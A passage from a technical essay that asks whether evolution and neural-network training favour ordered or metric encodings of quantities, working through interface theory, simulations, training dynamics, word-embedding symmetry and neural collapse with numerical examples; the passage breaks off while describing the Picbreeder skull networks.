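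The problem can arise with a single resource whose ideal amount changes. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* describes an animal with a code that suits Wednesday's needs. On Thursday the animal needs an amount of 75, but its code doesn't distinguish 75 from 25, which is far too little. To correct a shortage or an excess, an animal also has to know which of the two it has. Anderson made an objection of this kind in 2015, using interface theory's own main examples of oxygen, salt and glucose, which a body must keep returning to a middle value.

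Martínez models the argument numerically. An animal chooses among several resources by smell. Odour strength runs from 0 to 1, and the nose sends one of four signals for each resource. With a single hump-shaped payoff that peaks at 0.5, the best ordered code earns 0.48 on average and the best unordered one 0.67, as interface theory predicts. Martínez then adds bark colour, which bark beetles use along with smell to choose a host tree. The payoff now peaks at an odour strength of 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark. The animal sees the colour, and the nose's signal contains no information about it. An ordered code now earns 0.66, while the best unordered code earns 0.44. The ordered code earns more whenever the two peaks are more than roughly 0.15 apart.

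Berke and colleagues used simulated evolution to test whether natural selection favours encodings that keep order. Each agent saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green, according to a fixed assignment it inherited. It chose among resources 100 times and left offspring in proportion to its total payoff, with occasional mutations. Before each choice, the agent knew which payoff function applied, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and took a resource of that colour. Every payoff function rose in some places and fell in others, because a steadily rising one would have trivially favoured order.

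A code counts as veridical if all the red amounts lie on one side of all the green ones. Only about 1 per cent of the 2,048 possible codes are veridical. With one payoff function, such codes became the most common type in 8 per cent of simulations, usually because the payoff happened to be higher towards one end. That share rose to 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Two functions were enough if they differed sharply. When they overlapped by only about 10 per cent, veridical codes became the most common type in every simulation.

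The result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If salt tasted different to a hungry frog and a pregnant one, selection could tune a separate interface for each goal. Berke and colleagues think this is unlikely in people. They mention the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that the general claim remains controversial, that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could devote a dimension to each task, and that interface theory may apply to dung beetles.

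The simulations lacked a general proof, and Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, offers one in a preprint that has not yet had peer review. The model has a finite set of world states, a fixed code that gives each state a label, and a probability distribution over tasks. Each task assigns a payoff to every state, and the animal has to estimate that payoff from the label. The important quantity is the task distance between two states a and b,

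d²(a, b) = the average, over tasks, of (f(a) − f(b))²,

where f(a) is the payoff of state a in a given task. If the frog spends half its time on eggs and half on food, levels 1 and 9 are at a squared distance of (0 + 64) / 2 = 32, while neighbouring levels are at a squared distance of 1.

Dalla Riva proves that the average squared error can reach zero only if no two states with a positive task distance share a label, meaning that the code must separate every pair that some task with nonzero probability distinguishes. It can merge other states without adding error. Adding a task can increase the number of necessary distinctions but never reduce it, and for the frog the number rises from five to nine. With only one task, the theorem allows the payoff-tuned code that Hoffman and colleagues describe. Dalla Riva also shows that, in an idealised population, selection drives the code towards the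 best version that mutation can reach, and presents the argument as relevant to neural networks too.

### Different labels in no particular order

A code can separate states without ordering them. In Dalla Riva's model, exchanging the labels of any two groups of states leaves every error unchanged. Nine arbitrary names for the nine salt levels would serve the frog perfectly, because it could look up the egg payoff and the food payoff for each name. The theorem therefore supports distinctness, the lowest of Stevens's levels. It applies even when the payoffs have no order. If a single task assigns random payoffs from a continuous range, every state almost certainly has a different payoff, and the best code must separate all of them.

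Berke's agents treat red and green only as names, since they calculate an expected payoff for each colour and never use a relation between the colours. In the runs with 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of the final agents divided the amounts almost evenly, and codes with red for small amounts were as common as codes with green for small amounts. The agents evolved to give neighbouring amounts the same label. Martínez's animal does use a ranking of its four signals, preferring the highest on light bark and the lowest on dark bark. But that rule is built into the model, which pairs the unordered codes with an animal that always prefers the same end of the ranking. An animal that could learn a separate ranking for each bark colour would do just as well if the names of the four signals were shuffled.

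Grouping neighbouring levels still preserves some of the world's order, and it appears whenever labels are scarce. Suppose the frog has only three labels. If they cover levels 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, its average squared error over the two tasks is 0.59. If it instead tunes them to eggs, with one label for the middle three levels, one for the two levels on either side of those, and one for the extremes, the error is 3.43. Merging neighbouring levels adds little error because their payoffs are similar in both tasks.

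Signalling games give the same result for communication. A sender observes a state and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Gerhard Jäger and O'Connor have studied versions with graded payoffs, in which an act earns more the closer it is to the ideal one for that state. Suppose there are nine states in a line and three signals, and the receiver responds to the signals with the acts ideal for states 2, 5 and 8. The sender does best to choose the signal that leads to the nearest act, so states 1 to 3 share a signal, as do 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Other acts would move the boundaries, but the nearest-act rule always divides the states into unbroken runs. The rule doesn't determine which signal goes with which run, so red for low, green for high and blue for the middle would earn the same as any other assignment.

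### What noise, cost and new cases add

These models all assume that a signal arrives intact. Noise changes the result because it makes some signals easier to confuse than others. Suppose that five firing rates of a neuron stand for the values 1 to 5, and that the rate sometimes slips to the next one up or down. If the rates carry the values in order, each slip causes an error of 1. If they carry 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3, from lowest rate to highest, slips between neighbouring rates cause errors of 3, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.5. Without noise, both codes separate the five values perfectly. Of the 120 ways to assign five values to five rates, only the ordered one and its reverse have an average error as low as 1.

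This is the most direct argument that selection should favour order, but it works only if larger errors do more harm. If every mistake were equally fatal, as when one digit of a combination lock is wrong, the two codes would do equally well. The argument also requires that each signal be more easily mistaken for some signals than for others. Suppose instead that a slip could turn any signal into any of the other four with equal probability, as might happen with five neurons that each respond to one value and do not overlap. The average error would then be 2 for every assignment of signals to values, so selection would not favour any of them. It might even favour the separate neurons over the single graded one, provided they slipped less than half as often. Overlapping number neurons do meet the second requirement, since a little noise can make the pattern for 2 resemble the pattern for 3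 but hardly ever the pattern for 5.

Economy is another reason to expect order, since separate neurons take up more room. Shea lists it among the advantages of organized codes, because one mechanism can handle the whole range, as in the bee dance, whereas a piecemeal system needs a mechanism for each quantity. Berke and colleagues note that their simulations treat all codes as needing the same resources. A code with one boundary between red and green may be easier to build than one that switches colour several times, so including this difference would probably have helped the ordered codes.

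The frog also needs less memory with an ordered, evenly spaced encoding. With nine unrelated labels, it has to store nine payoffs for each task. If its internal states lie at equal intervals along a line, it can store the egg payoff as three numbers (the position, height and steepness of the hump) and the food payoff as two. This saving requires spacing as well as order, and it disappears if payoffs vary haphazardly from one level to the next, since the frog would then have to store all nine.

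An ordered code is most useful in cases the animal has never met. Suppose the frog has learned both payoffs at levels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and comes to a pool at level 4. With arbitrary labels, it has no basis for estimating the payoffs there. With evenly spaced states, it can average the payoffs at 3 and 5, which correctly gives 4 for eggs and 6 for food. The same method works at levels 2, 6 and 8. Selection can favour a way of learning that copes with new cases in general, if animals keep meeting them and similar states tend to have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues need the same assumption about payoffs. If payoffs were random, like those Prakash and colleagues count, the frog's average would be no better than a guess.

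The case for order is stronger than the case for faithful distances, because noise favours keeping neighbours together but does not require equal steps in the world to become equal steps in the code. Prakash and colleagues give the example of human hearing, in which the loudness of a 3,000-hertz tone grows as its amplitude to the power 0.67, so doubling the amplitude makes the tone sound only about 1.6 times as loud. Loudness always rises with amplitude, but equal increases in amplitude produce smaller and smaller increases in loudness. Similar laws hold for brightness, warmth and heaviness.

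Prakash and colleagues reply that physical measurements also come from observers, so such laws may relate two kinds of perception rather than perception and an independent world. Their reply concerns what exists independently of observers, but loudness still keeps the order of a quantity that instruments can measure, and an experiment on a brain or a network could test only that sort of order.

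## Why training should place similar values close together

Gradient descent can build an ordered code from random weights, whereas natural selection can favour one only if some animals already have it. But the training loss normally depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't directly reward an ordered arrangement of activations. Any order has to come from how networks compute, the sequence in which they learn regularities, or the training data. There are arguments for each of these sources, but some of them support a much weaker claim than metric structure.

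### Limits on slope

Divide a network at one of its layers. The part before that layer, the encoder, turns an input into an activation, and the part after it, the readout, turns the activation into an output. Both are usually smooth, in the sense that a small change going in makes a small change coming out. Let L be the largest slope of the readout, so that two activations a distance D apart never produce outputs more than LD apart. If the correct output is the number itself and the network gets it right, the outputs for a and b differ by |a − b|. Their activations must then satisfy

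‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≥ |a − b| / L.

With L = 2, the activations for 1 and 5 are at least 2 apart, and those for 1 and 2 are at least 0.5 apart. This condition keeps distant values separate but doesn't bring neighbours together. For example, a one-hot code for the five values meets it if scaled so that every pair is 4/L = 2 apart.

The encoder provides the other half of the argument. If its slope is at most K, similar inputs get similar activations. Suppose also that the inputs vary smoothly with the variable, so that the inputs for a and b are at most M|a − b| apart. Then

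|a − b| / L ≤ ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ KM|a − b|.

The upper limit is KLM times the lower one, and this factor measures how far the code can depart from an isometry. If it is 1, distances match exactly, up to scale. If it is 1.2, the distances between five values stay in the same order, because a gap of 4 becomes a distance of at least 4/L in the code and a gap of 3 becomes at most 3.6/L. If it is 3, a gap of 1 can be as long in the code as a gap of 3. Rescaling the activations doesn't change the factor, since doubling them doubles K and halves L.

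Gradient descent doesn't guarantee a small factor, although small starting weights and penalties on large weights both help. The condition on the inputs matters more. It is reasonable for the brightness of a lamp or the position of an object in a picture. But a language model receives tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. As one-hot inputs, the tokens for 3 and 4 are √2 apart, and so are the tokens for 3 and 300. The upper limit is K√2 for every pair, so it doesn't favor any order. If the output is also a token, the lower limit is the same for every pair too.

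### Too many states to memorise

In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that intelligent behaviour requires internal states that match the structure of the world. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat with about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels. Two pixels alone have 65,536 possible combinations, and the number of possible pictures is far greater than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so no learner could store a separate answer for each picture.

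Deep networks recognise cats with only tens of millions of weights. Poldrack attributes this to their architecture, which already suits the physical world. For example, they first combine pixels in small patches, which works because physical processes are mostly local.

The argument shows that a learner needs some structure, but not which structure. Suppose an answer depends on ten variables with ten values each. A complete table has 10 billion entries. If each variable makes a separate contribution to the answer, the learner can store one number per value, 100 in all, and the values can be arbitrary labels. If each contribution is also proportional to the value, ten slopes and a constant are enough. Nearly all of the reduction comes from treating the variables separately, and order only reduces the count from 100 to 11.

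Poldrack's cat example also shows that matching the world can require a network to discard order. To recognise the cat after it moves a few pixels, the network has to ignore the cat's exact position. Some ordered variables also have too few values for the problem to arise. A network that adds 0 to 6 days to a weekday faces only 49 combinations, which it could memorise.

His argument is stronger for new cases. Order would help a network handle values missing from its training data, as it helped the frog at an unfamiliar salt level. But gradient descent lowers the loss on the training examples, and a network can also achieve a low loss by memorising them.

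### Stronger patterns first

The way a network learns can produce order even when the inputs are arbitrary tokens. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) analysed a linear network with two layers of weights. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network has to output the item's properties, such as being able to fly. A single linear layer can compute any function that two can, but the two-layer network learns differently.

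The analysis splits the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and has a strength s. With animals and plants, a strong mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. If the weights start small and random, the inputs are uncorrelated and the learning steps are small, each mode grows along an S-shaped curve. It is nearly complete at time

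t ≈ (τ / s) ln(s / ε),

where ε is its tiny initial strength and τ sets the time scale. A mode that is twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long to learn. With only one layer of weights, all modes take about the same time.

The theory can be worked through for five ordered items with cumulative properties. Item 1 has the properties (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), item 2 has (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on up to item 5, which has all five. The counting networks that Grant and colleagues trained had similar targets, since each higher count meant one more symbol to produce. (Those networks were recurrent and nonlinear, so the numbers below don't carry over exactly.)

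Any two of the five items share as many properties as the smaller of their two numbers. The strengths of the five modes are 1/(2 sin((2k − 1)π/22)) for k = 1 to 5, or 3.51, 1.20, 0.76, 0.59 and 0.52. The strongest mode gives the items values that increase with item number: 0.17, 0.33, 0.46, 0.55 and 0.60. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the modes are complete at about 2.3τ, 5.9τ, 8.7τ, 10.7τ and 12.0τ. At 2τ, the strongest mode has reached over 99 per cent of its final strength and the second strongest less than 10 per cent, so the items lie almost on a line.

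An item's position along a mode is its value in that mode's pattern, multiplied by the square root of the mode's current strength. The table gives the resulting distances in the hidden layer and the distances between the target outputs.

| Distance from item 1 to | Strongest mode only | After training | Target outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| item 2 | 0.29 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| item 3 | 0.54 | 1.29 | 1.41 |
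| item 4 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| item 5 | 0.80 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

The items stay in order through the end of training, but the distances between them become more equal. With only the strongest mode, item 5 is 2.7 times as far from item 1 as item 2 is. After training, it is only 1.4 times as far, because the weaker modes mostly push neighbours apart. The order comes only from the outputs, where neighbours share most of their properties. If each item instead had one property of its own, all five modes would be equally strong and every pair would end up equally far apart.

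The geometry a network learns depends on the size of its starting weights as well as on the task. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks with different small random starting weights develop nearly the same pattern of similarities between items. Networks with large starting weights can learn the same outputs with different patterns of similarity.

### When activations merge or separate

*When Representations Align* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to nonlinear networks by following two inputs. The analysis assumes that the encoder and readout are smooth, and that the network is flexible enough for gradient descent to adjust both of their slopes freely.

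Suppose that two inputs have the same target and the network already gets one of them right. It can correct the other by changing the readout, or by moving the second activation towards the first, where the readout already gives the right answer. The second route pulls the activations together. If the targets differ, the activations have to move apart, because one activation can't produce two outputs. For small initial weights, the theory predicts a final distance of

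‖h₁ − h₂‖² = c × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ × ‖y₁ − y₂‖,

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations, x₁ and x₂ the inputs, y₁ and y₂ the targets, and c depends on how fast the two halves of the network learn. Two inputs with the same target should therefore merge completely.

If we apply the formula to every pair of values, the type of code depends on the inputs and targets. When both are evenly spaced, as with a lamp's brightness and a numerical estimate of it, the distance between activations is proportional to the gap between values, and the code is metric. When the inputs are tokens and the targets are numerical, the distance grows as the square root of the gap, so values four steps apart have activations only twice as far apart as values one step apart. When both inputs and targets are tokens, the activations for every pair of values are equally far apart.

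The formula is also nearly right for the five items with cumulative properties. It predicts that the distances from item 1 to items 2 through 5 are in the ratio 1 : 1.19 : 1.32 : 1.41, and the linear network ends with 1 : 1.15 : 1.25 : 1.37. This close agreement is somewhat surprising because the formula leaves out any effect of the other items on each pair.

Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to large datasets, where its predicted distances can violate the triangle inequality. After a correction for this, the predictions for 100 images of handwritten digits correlated at 0.70 with the distances in a trained network. In a task with four inputs and two answers, a 20-layer network merged both pairs of inputs that shared an answer, as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one. With large initial weights, the theory predicts that the final distance depends on the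 inputs and the random initialization rather than the targets.

### Waves in the statistics of text

The words "Monday" and "Tuesday" are unrelated as tokens, but they appear in related places. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this alone can produce ordered codes. Their theory is about word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based on which words appear near each other. For words i and j, it uses the quantity

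M = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 for words that meet twice as often. In the simplest version of the theory, if the lists are long enough, multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives exactly M. The geometry of the words is then a copy of the co-occurrence table.

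Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words such as months, M depends only on the distance between the two values, so January and March have the same M as June and August. Their worked examples are months and years, and the same proof covers weekdays.

Number the days from 0 to 6 and let C(g) be the value of M for days g apart, where g is at most 3 because the week wraps round. Take a wave with n cycles per week, whose value on day j is cos(θj), with θ = 2πn/7. To multiply the table by this wave, take each day in turn and add up the wave's values on all seven days, weighting each by its co-occurrence with that day. The days g ahead and g behind have equal weight, and

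cos(θ(j + g)) + cos(θ(j − g)) = 2 cos(θg) cos(θj).

Every sum is therefore the original wave multiplied by the same number,

λₙ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos θ + 2C(2) cos 2θ + 2C(3) cos 3θ.

Since the table only rescales the wave, the wave is one of the table's modes, with strength λₙ. The same holds for the sine wave with n cycles. Together, the two waves give day j the coordinates

√(2λₙ/7) × (cos(2πnj/7), sin(2πnj/7)),

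which is a point on a circle. There are three such circles, for n = 1, 2 and 3. (The wave with n = 0 is constant and moves all the days by the same amount.)

Suppose C is 1 at zero separation and halves with each day of separation, giving 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days one, two and three apart. The strengths are λ₁ = 1.29, λ₂ = 0.48 and λ₃ = 0.36. The strongest circle has a radius of 0.61 and places the days in calendar order, 51.4 degrees apart. The other two, with radii of 0.37 and 0.32, bend the loop out of the first circle's plane.

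On the strongest circle, the straight-line distance is 0.53 between adjacent days, 0.95 between days two apart and 1.18 between days three apart. With all three circles, the squared distance is 2(C(0) − C(g)), which gives distances of 1.00, 1.22 and 1.32. The days are still in order around the week, but their spacing depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls.

Symmetry gives calendar order only if co-occurrence also falls with distance in a suitable way. If days three apart occurred together most often and all other pairs equally often, the wave with two cycles would be the strongest, and it would arrange the days around a circle in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. If all pairs occurred together equally often, no wave would stand out and all seven days would be equally far apart. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially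 with distance for months and years on Wikipedia. Days of the week probably fit the symmetry assumption less well, because "Saturday" and "Sunday" must often appear together as the weekend. Still, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the days in order around a loop in the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

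Years don't wrap round, so their waves need not fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The strongest two trace an open, bent curve, and the weaker ones add ripples. A linear probe can nevertheless read the year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For evenly spaced values of a single variable, Karkada and colleagues prove that the smallest possible squared error shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/r, where r is the number of components the probe can use. (The proof is for a periodic range, but they see the same pattern for years.)

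Embeddings can capture the order of values even without direct data on how those values co-occur. Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words and set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in order around a circle. They recovered the order from how the months co-occur with other seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

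The proofs cover word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words. A language model also uses context, which lets it distinguish the month of May from the verb "may". The predicted shapes resemble those measured in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but no theorem guarantees this. Real text also breaks the symmetry in places. For example, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss them.

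### Distance along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a variable as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. The paper starts from the continuous correspondence hypothesis, which holds that a continuous, one-to-one mapping links the values to the directions of the activations that represent them. A direction here is the part of an activation that represents the variable, rescaled to length 1.

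For a closed and bounded set of values, the reverse mapping must be continuous too. A range of dates then becomes a curve that never crosses itself, and a cycle becomes a closed loop. The curve must pass through the dates in order, forwards or backwards, so the hypothesis predicts order along the manifold. It doesn't predict distance, because the curve can stretch some decades and squeeze others. For separate values, such as five counts or seven weekdays, it predicts only distinct points, because any assignment of points to isolated values is continuous, including a one-hot code.

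To get distance, Modell and colleagues add a hypothesis about cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations. When two values are close together, a distance d apart, they assume that the cosine equals g(d²), where g is a smooth function that falls as d² increases from zero. Since the activations have length 1,

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = 2 − 2 cos(angle) = 2(g(0) − g(d²)) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Here g(0) is 1, because any activation has a cosine of 1 with itself, and g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. Taking the square root gives a distance of about √(−2g′(0)) × d.

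Dividing a longer stretch of the variable into shorter and shorter steps makes the total approximation error go to zero, because the error in each step shrinks much faster than the step itself. The length of the curve between two values is therefore exactly √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between them. The circle in the opening section, with 30 degrees per step, is a simple case. Its cosine similarity is cos(πd/6), so the constant is π/6, or about 0.52, which is the length of one step along the arc.

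The cosine similarity of distant values doesn't affect the result, even if it rises again, but its behaviour at very short distances does. Karkada and colleagues found that similarity falls exponentially, which means it starts to drop in direct proportion to d. The squared distance between activations is then proportional to d instead of d² at short distances, and the curve has no finite length. For example, if similarity is e^(−d/10), with d in years, the distances between activations add up to 4.36 over ten one-year steps and 6.25 over twenty half-year steps covering the same decade. The total would keep increasing with shorter steps.

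The two theories are compatible if only the strongest waves remain. A sum of a few waves is smooth, so the argument about short steps applies again. When the values form a cycle, such a sum also moves at a constant rate, so length along the loop is proportional to the gap between values. This may explain why Modell and colleagues, who got mixed results for colours, years and dates, usually had to keep only a few dimensions before distances looked right.

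Their theorem extends proportional distances from short steps to long ones, but it doesn't explain why training should make the short steps proportional. They do suggest why the curve bends. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums, and a weighted sum can recover a value z from a simple arc. If the curve also bends in proportion to z², a weighted sum can recover any quadratic function of z, including a payoff that rises and then falls. This explains why the curve takes up extra dimensions, but not why values are evenly spaced along it.

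### Which arguments predict order

| Argument | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on slope | Inputs and outputs that vary smoothly with the value | Approximate distance, and order if the factor KLM is small |
| Too many states | More combinations than a learner can store | Neither order nor distance |
| Stronger patterns first | Small initial weights, and outputs that neighbours share | Order, with flattened distances |
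| Merging and separating | Small initial weights and a flexible network | Order if the inputs or the targets are ordered, distance if both are evenly spaced |
| Waves in text | Co-occurrence that depends on the gap and falls with it | Order round a loop or along a curve, with distances set by co-occurrence |
| Continuous correspondence | A continuous variable | Order along the curve |
| The same, with smooth similarity at short range | Steps that are already proportional when very short | Distance along the curve |

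When training produces the order, that order is already present in the inputs, the targets or the surrounding text. If the tokens are arbitrary, the targets are separate labels, and nearby values share no more context than distant ones, these arguments give no reason to expect a network to place 3 closer to 4 than to 20.

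## The case that networks keep only what the objective rewards

If the loss penalizes confusing 3 with 4 as much as confusing 3 with 20, training should separate both pairs as widely as it can, which may leave all three numbers equally far apart. On this view, networks keep the distinctions that lower the loss, and they preserve order only if the loss rewards it. Hoffman and his colleagues make a parallel claim about evolution, with payoff in place of the loss.

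The prediction error depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for an ordered set of hidden states as for a shuffled set with a matching readout. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which tends to remove structure that doesn't affect the outputs. Training would therefore favour order only if it lowered the objective, for example by allowing a readout with smaller weights.

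### Age bands at equal distances

The best evidence for this view comes from classifiers. One example is a network that sorts photographs of faces into five age bands: 0–19, 20–39, 40–59, 60–79, and 80 or over. Its last layer computes a score for each band as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The target is one-hot, with 1 for the correct band and 0 for the others. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct band.

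In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) continued to train classifiers after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training images. The 480 networks covered three architectures and seven standard image datasets with equally common classes. Activations for images of the same class shrank towards their average. Measured from their common centre, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between every pair, where K is the number of classes. The last layer's weights for each class aligned with that class's average, so the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

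For five classes the cosine is −0.25, an angle of about 104 degrees. If each average is 1 unit from the centre, every pair is 1.58 units apart. Five directions can't all be further apart than this. The sum of five unit vectors has squared length 5 + 20c, where c is the average cosine between them. A squared length can't be negative, so c can't be below −0.25.

The loss keeps falling after the network stops making mistakes because the probability of the correct band never reaches 1. If the correct score leads each of the other four by m, the loss is ln(1 + 4e^(−m)), which is 0.43 for m = 2 and 0.027 for m = 5. Suppose instead that the network kept the bands in order, so that a child's photograph scored 2 more for its own band than for 20–39, 4 more than for 40–59, and 6 and 8 more than for the last two. The average lead is still 5, but the loss is 0.145, more than five times as high, mostly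 because the lead over the neighbouring band is so narrow. Training can therefore lower the loss by pushing neighbours apart, even if this narrows the lead over the oldest band, which is wider than it needs to be. Weight decay limits how large the leads can grow, and within that limit equal leads give the lowest loss.

The result is a nominal encoding, even though ages have an order. Any two class averages could exchange places without changing a single distance, which is Stevens's test for a nominal scale. Cross-entropy with one-hot targets treats the bands in the same way, since a probability of 0.1 on the next band costs exactly as much as 0.1 on the furthest one. Two of the datasets that Papyan and colleagues used contain digits, from handwriting and from house numbers, and the averages for those ten classes also moved towards equal angles. (A written 3 looks no more like a 4 than like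 an 8, so the images gave no support to numerical order either. Photographs of faces would.)

The standard explanation uses a simplified model from *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020), which treats the last hidden activations as numbers that training can set freely, whatever the image. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) uses this model, with squared error in place of cross-entropy, to study how much depends on the way the labels are encoded. It proves that, for equally common classes, activations within a class merge under any labels, but the equal angles depend on the labels. One-hot labels are all the same distance apart and, measured from their centre, already form the arrangement that Papyan and colleagues found.

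*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without treating the activations as free variables. It shows that, in deep networks that end in many linear layers, the last hidden activations are roughly a rotated and rescaled copy of the targets under certain conditions.

Mixon and colleagues' simplification leaves out the images, which are an obvious source of order. A 39-year-old and a 41-year-old look much alike, so an encoder whose output can't change sharply in response to small changes in its input would give them similar activations, even though they belong to different age bands. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) includes the inputs and still derives class averages at right angles to one another. However, its result covers only shallow networks and classes whose inputs point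 in clearly different directions.

Collapse may also describe how networks represent training images better than how they represent new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that it does not appear on test images. In several of their settings, networks with more collapse on the training data did worse on new images or after transfer to a new task. Papyan and colleagues had instead reported that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed.

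A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary, but it doesn't meet the conditions for this kind of collapse. Most passages of text could continue in several ways, so its training error never falls to zero. K equally spaced points also need K − 1 dimensions, and vocabularies are usually much larger than the number of units in a layer. Training may still push competing tokens apart, but it can't space them all equally.

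### When the target is a number

The geometry of a network's activations depends on the target it is trained to predict. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict numbers on six datasets. Three came from simulated robots, two from a driving simulator, and one from about 25,000 photographs of faces labeled with the person's age. Each example had one to three target numbers. By the end of training, the activations in the last hidden layer had collapsed onto as many dimensions as there were targets, so for age, a single target, they lay almost along a line.

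A theorem in the same paper, which also assumes freely adjustable activations, shows that the encoding is metric. With one target, each activation is a fixed direction multiplied by the difference between that example's target and the average. If the average age is 35, the activations for 25 and 45 lie equally far from the centre on opposite sides, and the activation for 55 lies twice as far from the centre as the one for 45.

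At the last hidden layer, though, part of this result is automatic. The output is a weighted sum of the activation's components, so if the activations lie on a line and the predictions are accurate, equal steps in age must be equal steps along the line. Training still has to remove the other dimensions, and this depends on weight decay. Without weight decay, the theorem allows infinitely many arrangements with the same loss, and the experiments showed no collapse. A small amount of weight decay was enough to cause collapse.

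Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in earlier layers too, mainly those nearest the output. On several of the same datasets, including the faces, the arrangement of the activations in the collapsed layers closely matched that of the targets, using a measure that ignores rotation and scale. A match in these earlier layers is better evidence than one at the last hidden layer, because the network could in principle have straightened out a tangled code in the layers that remained. One dataset recorded four measurements of the same program's running time, so the four target numbers were nearly redundant, and networks that collapsed learned this lower dimension instead of using all four.

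Researchers can also train a network on the order of age bands without specifying how far apart they are. Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression*, analysed networks that output a single number, with increasing thresholds that divide its range into bands. The loss depends on the probability that this number, plus random noise, falls within the correct band. They prove that, for fixed thresholds and freely adjustable activations, the average activations for each class lie on one line, in class order, and they report supporting experiments on various datasets.

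The thresholds determine the spacing on that line. With symmetric noise and almost no weight penalty, the best position for a middle band is halfway between its two thresholds. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 5 and 6, the three middle bands sit at 0.5, 3 and 5.5, even though each covers 20 years. The loss therefore guarantees the order of the bands but not the distances between them. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) applies the idea to robots, adding a pretraining stage that arranges visual features in the order of the available navigation actions.

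Besides one-hot labels and a single number, the five age bands could have cumulative labels, which record whether the person is at least 20, 40, 60 and 80. The youngest band is then (0, 0, 0, 0), the next (1, 0, 0, 0), and the oldest (1, 1, 1, 1). The table shows how closely the geometry follows the labels. It gives the distances between the class averages that minimise squared error in the simplified model, with equally common bands and a very light weight penalty. Each column is scaled so that the two youngest bands are 1 apart.

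| Bands compared | One-hot labels | Cumulative labels | A single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 and 20–39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0–19 and 40–59 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 2.00 |
| 0–19 and 60–79 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 3.00 |
| 0–19 and 80 or over | 1.00 | 1.41 | 4.00 |

All three networks identified the correct band every time. The cumulative labels preserve order but flatten the distances, much as they did for the five items in the linear network that Saxe and colleagues' theory describes. These results show that training does not always destroy order, but they still fit the claim that order survives when the loss rewards it.

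### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, worry about a different loss of structure. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can also plot each hidden unit's response at every pixel, which lets them see everything the network computes.

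One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and a program mutated the networks behind them to produce new images. This process had no fixed target, and the networks started small and gained units and connections over many generations. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing what it computes, then used gradient descent to train another network to reproduce its picture.

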